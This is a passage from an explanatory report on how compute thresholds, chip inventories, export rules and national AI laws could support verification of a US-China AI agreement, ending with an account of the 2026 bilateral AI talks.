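Some critics object to training compute as a measure altogether. Sara Hooker, an AI researcher, argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Developers can improve a model after its main training, or let it use more compute each time it answers a question. A treaty could therefore verify the size of every training run and still miss a dangerous model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* concedes that proving a model stayed below a limit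 does not prove that the limit was sensible.

This objection is stronger against a treaty that relies on a single number than against a register of chips. Developers need chips whatever they use their computing for, so an inventory would still show which countries could carry out the largest projects, though it would reveal less about what they had achieved.

### What companies already have to declare

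The European Union comes closest to requiring notice of a training run. Under its AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose systemic risk. Its provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model passing that figure, or of learning that it will. The data centre in the example would reach that figure in about 14 and a half days. The provider must also keep records of training compute, training time and energy use, which the Commission's AI Office can request.

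California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must report serious safety incidents to the state, and the largest must also publish a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, also covers safety plans and incidents. Neither law requires developers to list chips and their locations.

The United States briefly had a rule closer to START I's data base. In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered companies to report large computing clusters, including their location and computing power. The threshold was 10²⁰ operations a second, or 100,000 of the chips in the example. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

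Export controls now produce some of this information for another purpose. In November 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule to stop Chinese and other restricted companies from renting advanced American chips through data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026). Suppliers need a licence if they know a data centre will give such a company more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates this to about 750 H100 or H200 chips. At 40 per cent of their top speed, 750 H100s would take almost 13 months to reach 10²⁵ operations.

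Several parts of the rule would suit a treaty. The threshold covers linked data centres as well as single ones, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), so an owner cannot avoid it just by dividing the chips among several buildings. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a data centre may need new permission if it starts using its existing chips to serve a restricted company. Suppliers are also expected to keep records of data centres' checks on who owns their customers.

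The rule requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies based in the United States are exempt, but the exemption comes with a reporting duty. The law firm Katten says the recipients must report monthly, while Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says whoever exports or transfers the chips must report. The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia's trade minister announced a duty on data centres to disclose their chip imports and power use. If Malaysia introduces this duty, its government would have two of the figures that an outside inspector would most want to compare.

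The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would have required export-controlled chips to include a way to verify their location. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes export enforcement as a chance to test such methods before they are needed for an international agreement.

Under all these duties, the information goes to a company's regulator or supplier. None gives China or the United States a right to the other's data. They could still make a later exchange easier, because a government cannot declare chips that it doesn't know about. Most governments have no record of the AI chips on their territory comparable to the US Air Force's internal records of its bombers.

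### Talks between Washington and Beijing

As of December 2026, the US and China had not publicly agreed to exchange data on chips, data centres or training runs. In September, Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a regular dialogue about AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Both governments' announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), describe the dialogue as an exchange of views on risks and benefits. The White House announcement uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", while the Chinese one uses "AI".

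The AI incident channel is more like the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which carried messages that other agreements required, than like START I's declared data base. According to the Greek technology site InfoCom, the two governments have not said which incidents would qualify or what information they would share.

Paul Triolo, a China technology specialist quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says each government would first need a domestic system requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to share. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship can support. He sees China as close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, which gives neither side much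 reason to accept limits.

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). This could help each country test its own models, but sharing a test method would not by itself reveal the results or the amount of computing behind a model. He did not mention chip inventories or training records in the reported remarks.

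After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen later that month, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. The agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Declaring chip numbers would not help much with checking compliance, because the promise concerns who makes a decision, not how much computing a country has.

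The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the two governments had scheduled another round of the AI dialogue for 27 November. Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent had led the September round. There seems to be no public account of what the November round produced.
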